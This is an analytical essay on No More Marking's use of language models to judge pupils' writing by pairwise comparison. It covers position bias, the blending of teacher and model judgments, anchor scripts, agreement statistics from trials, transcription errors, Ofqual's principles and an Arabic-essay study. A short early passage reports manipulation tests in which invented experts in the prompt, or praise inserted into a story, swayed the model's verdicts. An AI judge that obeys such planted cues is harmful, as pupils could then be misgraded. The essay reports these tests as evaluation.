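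No More Marking's early tests of comparison by language models also went badly. In its *Superintelligent judges*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 398 comparisons of 48 stories by ten-year-olds, and 23 per cent of its decisions changed when the stories swapped places. The company contrasts this with its database of 37 million human decisions, in which people chose the script on the left 51 per cent of the time, a bias of less than 0.1 logits and much smaller than that of some models. But the two percentages measure different things, because people could have almost no overall preference for the left and still often make different decisions about particular pairs when the scripts swapped places.

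The model was also easy to mislead. When the prompt included two invented experts who preferred the weaker story, it reversed 75 per cent of its original decisions. Sentences added to the stories could also change its decisions. In that last test, though, the company added praise to one story and criticism to the other, which made the attack easier than it would be for a pupil, who can tamper with only one of the two.

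### How people and models share the judging

In the current system, a model first transcribes each handwritten script. A model then reads two transcriptions at a time, with some criteria, and chooses the better piece. In the first trial, the model made every decision twice to counter position bias, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment*. Teachers also compare some of the scripts, and the software fits one scale to the teachers' and the model's choices together.

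The company recommends the usual ten comparisons per script, with teachers making 10 per cent of them and the model making the rest. Each comparison involves two scripts, so teachers judge each script about twice and the model judges it about eighteen times.

When a model makes eighteen of a story's twenty comparisons and teachers make the other two, the teachers can notice the model's errors but can't do much to correct them. If the model undervalues the story by 1 logit in all eighteen comparisons and the teachers judge it fairly, the story will still end up about 0.9 logits too low. In an all-human exercise, many teachers could share the twenty comparisons, and their mistakes would partly cancel out.

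### Anchor scripts

Comparing pieces of writing with each other doesn't measure them against an outside standard. No More Marking converts the fitted scale to numbers that are easier to read, but this doesn't add such a standard. In an example from its *How is a scaled score calculated?*, multiplying by 4 and adding 17.2 turns scores from −2.8 to 3.2 into scores from 6 to 30, and a class of poor writers could get the same range.

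Anchor scripts link separate judging sessions. They already have scores from an earlier session, and judges compare them with the new scripts. The program keeps the anchors at their old scores and places the new scripts around them. If a class mostly beats anchors from the middle of the national scale, its scores will be above the national average. In *Using anchors to link judging sessions*, No More Marking reports that links were very stable when one script in five was an anchor. The company provides sets of anchors that cover the range for a year group. Its *Adding anchors to a custom task* explains that schools need them to get valid "writing ages", which express a score as the age at which it would be typical.

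Anchors apply an existing standard to later assessments, but someone has to set that standard first. To do this, No More Marking suggests either including several scripts of known standard or reviewing the final ranking and deciding where to put the boundaries. It advises schools to set the standard only once and rely on anchors afterwards.

Replacing people with models can make these links less reliable. If the anchors' scores came from teachers' choices and the model gives more weight to length than teachers do, a class that writes longer pieces will score higher relative to the anchors without writing better. This could be checked by fitting the scale without fixing the anchors' scores, then comparing the scores the anchors get from the model's choices with their original ones.

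The company has some indirect evidence on this from an assessment of Year 3 pupils, who are seven or eight. Almost half the schools chose model judges. Both groups of schools had an average score of 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with model judges and 46 without, so a pupil two standard deviations above average would score 571 with model judges and 585 without. The company isn't sure why the scores were less spread out with model judges.

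Less random error in the models' scale could explain part of the difference. But if the human scores had a reliability of 0.85, removing all their error would reduce the standard deviation only to about 42. The schools chose their own group, so the pupils may have differed between groups. Models may also distinguish less sharply between pupils at the extremes, as they did when they marked university essays one at a time in the Cambridge study.

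### The trials

| Assessment | Scripts | Human decisions | Agreement with the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, Year 7 | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% |
| Second trial, Year 6 | 3,851 | 3,825 | 82% |
| Years 7 to 9 | about 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% |
| History essays | about 4,000 | – | 77% |
| One Year 9 class | 26 | 26 | 62% |

Pupils are ten or eleven in Year 6 and thirteen or fourteen in Year 9. The second trial comes from No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* and the largest comes from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*.

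The agreement figures compare each choice a teacher made with the final scale, not with a single verdict from the model. No More Marking told a reader that it checks whether the script the teacher chose finished higher on the scale than the other script. That scale combines about twenty judgments of each script, including the choice being checked.

In the company's previous Year 7 assessment, people agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time, according to Schools Week. Christodoulou and Wheadon, the company's director of education and its chief executive, put the figure at about 85 per cent in their later review, *The black box of AI assessment*. At that rate, each teacher agrees with the majority of teachers from 85 per cent of the time, if disagreements are concentrated in a few pairs of pupils' work, to 92 per cent, if they are spread over many. A scale that averages many judgments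 should therefore reach at least 85 per cent agreement with teachers if it reflects what they value. The company's scale falls slightly short, at 83 per cent.

Even this comparison is rough, because the 81 and 87 per cent come from different assessments, and judges agree less often when scripts are close in quality. Some of the gap may reflect closer pairs rather than worse judging. The company could settle this by having two teachers and the model judge the same pairs.

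The company attributes the 62 per cent agreement in the Year 9 class to the scripts being close in quality, since the pupils had a narrow range of ability. However, a narrow range should also have lowered the reliability, which No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* reports as 0.88. With twenty appearances per script, that reliability implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 logits, and a teacher who shared the scale would agree with the model on nearly 80 per cent of random pairs. The high reliability and low agreement could mean that the model judged consistently, but on qualities the teacher valued less.

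They could also be due to chance. Sixteen agreements out of 26 has a margin of error from about 43 to 80 per cent, so the result is consistent with both random choices and good agreement. The recommended number of human decisions for a single class is therefore far too small to validate the model. The teacher had also read drafts of the work, and spent an average of 41.5 seconds on each decision, including the time to dictate a comment.

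### Large disagreements

The company argues that the size of disagreements matters more than their number. The assessment of about 70,000 scripts produced 22,913 disagreements. Half involved scripts no more than 15 points apart, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 40 points. In 324 cases, or about one human decision in 400, the scripts were more than 80 points apart. In the Year 6 trial, the rate was about one in 180.

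This is more reassuring about large errors than about moderate ones. A tenth of the disagreements in the larger assessment, about 2,300, involved gaps of more than 45 points, which is more than a standard deviation. Smaller gaps can also affect what a school tells a parent. In the Year 6 trial, the company translated an average gain of 12 points into eleven months of writing age.

No More Marking's staff reviewed the largest disagreements between teachers and the model, and asked schools to do the same. They concluded that the teacher had made the mistake in every case, usually by pressing the wrong button or being put off by poor handwriting. The company's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* describes a teacher who looked again at her choice and accepted that handwriting had influenced her. No More Marking also acknowledges a few smaller disagreements where it thinks the model was wrong.

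The way these cases are selected makes it likely that the mistakes will be human. Each case compares a single click by a teacher with the combined result of many judgments. A teacher's wrong click therefore stands out, but an equally bad choice by the model stays off the list because the model's other choices outweigh it. Only an error that the model repeats across most of a script's comparisons can appear as a large disagreement. Knowing which verdict was the model's could also have swayed the reviewers. A stronger review would hide this from them and include pairs on which a single model decision went against the scale.

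### Errors in transcription

Transcription produces errors that repeat across comparisons. Models sometimes transcribe a young child's marks as sentences the child didn't write. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions* warns that a script no person can read may come out as complex, sophisticated prose and then win its comparisons. The company stresses that the transcription is at fault, not the judging, but the pupil's score is still wrong, and more comparisons of the same transcription won't correct it.

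The company advises schools to check the transcriptions, look into surprising results and perhaps exclude unreadable scripts. Schools can also replace model judgments with human ones. Poor handwriting also affects human judges, since one teacher may decipher a script that another gives up on. Accurate transcription removes the influence of untidy handwriting, but the model introduces a new error when it improves what the child wrote.

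A teacher who commented on the No More Marking post from February 2026 said that their school was thinking of limiting models to 50 per cent of the judging for young writers. People would then see each script about ten times instead of twice. The teacher said this would help to expose bad transcriptions, which often showed up in the misfit statistics too. The teacher also said that when models did most of the judging, staff saw so few pieces that they found it hard to form a view of the year group's progress.

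### Ofqual's principles

Ofqual does not allow examination boards to use AI as the sole means of deciding a mark in high-stakes qualifications such as GCSEs. In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) described the technology as "nowhere near ready" to take over. No More Marking's national projects mostly assess younger pupils, but the company wants to move into GCSE assessment, where it would have to combine judgments of several questions into one grade.

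The reasoning behind Ofqual's position is also relevant to lower-stakes tests. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, Williamson (2026) sets out four claims a developer might make about automated marks: that they predict the marks people would give, complement human marking, replicate it or improve on it. Agreement with people can, on its own, support only the claim of prediction, because a system can predict marks from features that have nothing to do with good writing.

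No More Marking says that its models not only predict human judgments but also correct human mistakes and, in some ways, reward what people want better than people do. It has evidence besides the models' agreement with people. In the first trial, 2,297 pupils' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their scores on a similar assessment the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two earlier human-judged assessments. Christodoulou and Wheadon add that the models' scores rise with age along the expected curve. But pupils also write more as they get older, and those who write a lot one term probably do so the next, so a judge that measured mainly length might pass both tests. The company plans to compare its scores with results from reading and mathematics tests, and to study attempts to trick the models and changes in how teachers teach.

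Williamson also quotes guidance from the testing organisation ETS that disagreements between automated and human marks are "not parallel" to those between two people. Two people usually disagree because one of them is idiosyncratic, but a model may also differ from people systematically, and the difference may affect a particular group of pupils, for instance if the model is harsher about spelling. An overall agreement rate of 83 per cent would conceal this if the group were small. The company could test for it directly by checking whether, in its 133,983 human decisions, teachers choose scripts by, say, pupils who are learning English more often than the scale predicts.

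### An outside test with Arabic essays

Some independent evidence on comparison by models comes from a 2026 study in the journal *Language Testing in Asia*, by Alzarahni and colleagues. RM Compare's *Beyond the Black Box* summarises it, and uses it to promote a product that checks AI marks against human comparisons. Four groups of judges compared 90 Arabic essays:

| Judges | SSR | Correlation with the experts' scale |
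|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.83 | – |
| Crowdsourced workers | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Students judging peers | 0.54 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o is an old model, but its result shows that a high SSR can be weak evidence of agreement with people. If the SSRs are accurate and the judges valued the same things, the correlation with the experts' scale should have been about 0.90 for GPT-4o's scale and about 0.81 for the workers' scale. GPT-4o's correlation fell further below its expected value, so the workers seem to have shared more of the experts' view of quality, although their scale contained far more random error.

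In the same study, GPT-4o's scale accounted for 42 per cent of the variance in experts' rubric scores, compared with 29 per cent for the scale from experts' own comparisons. Whether GPT-4o matches experts better or worse than the crowdsourced workers do therefore depends on whether the experts compared the essays or scored them.
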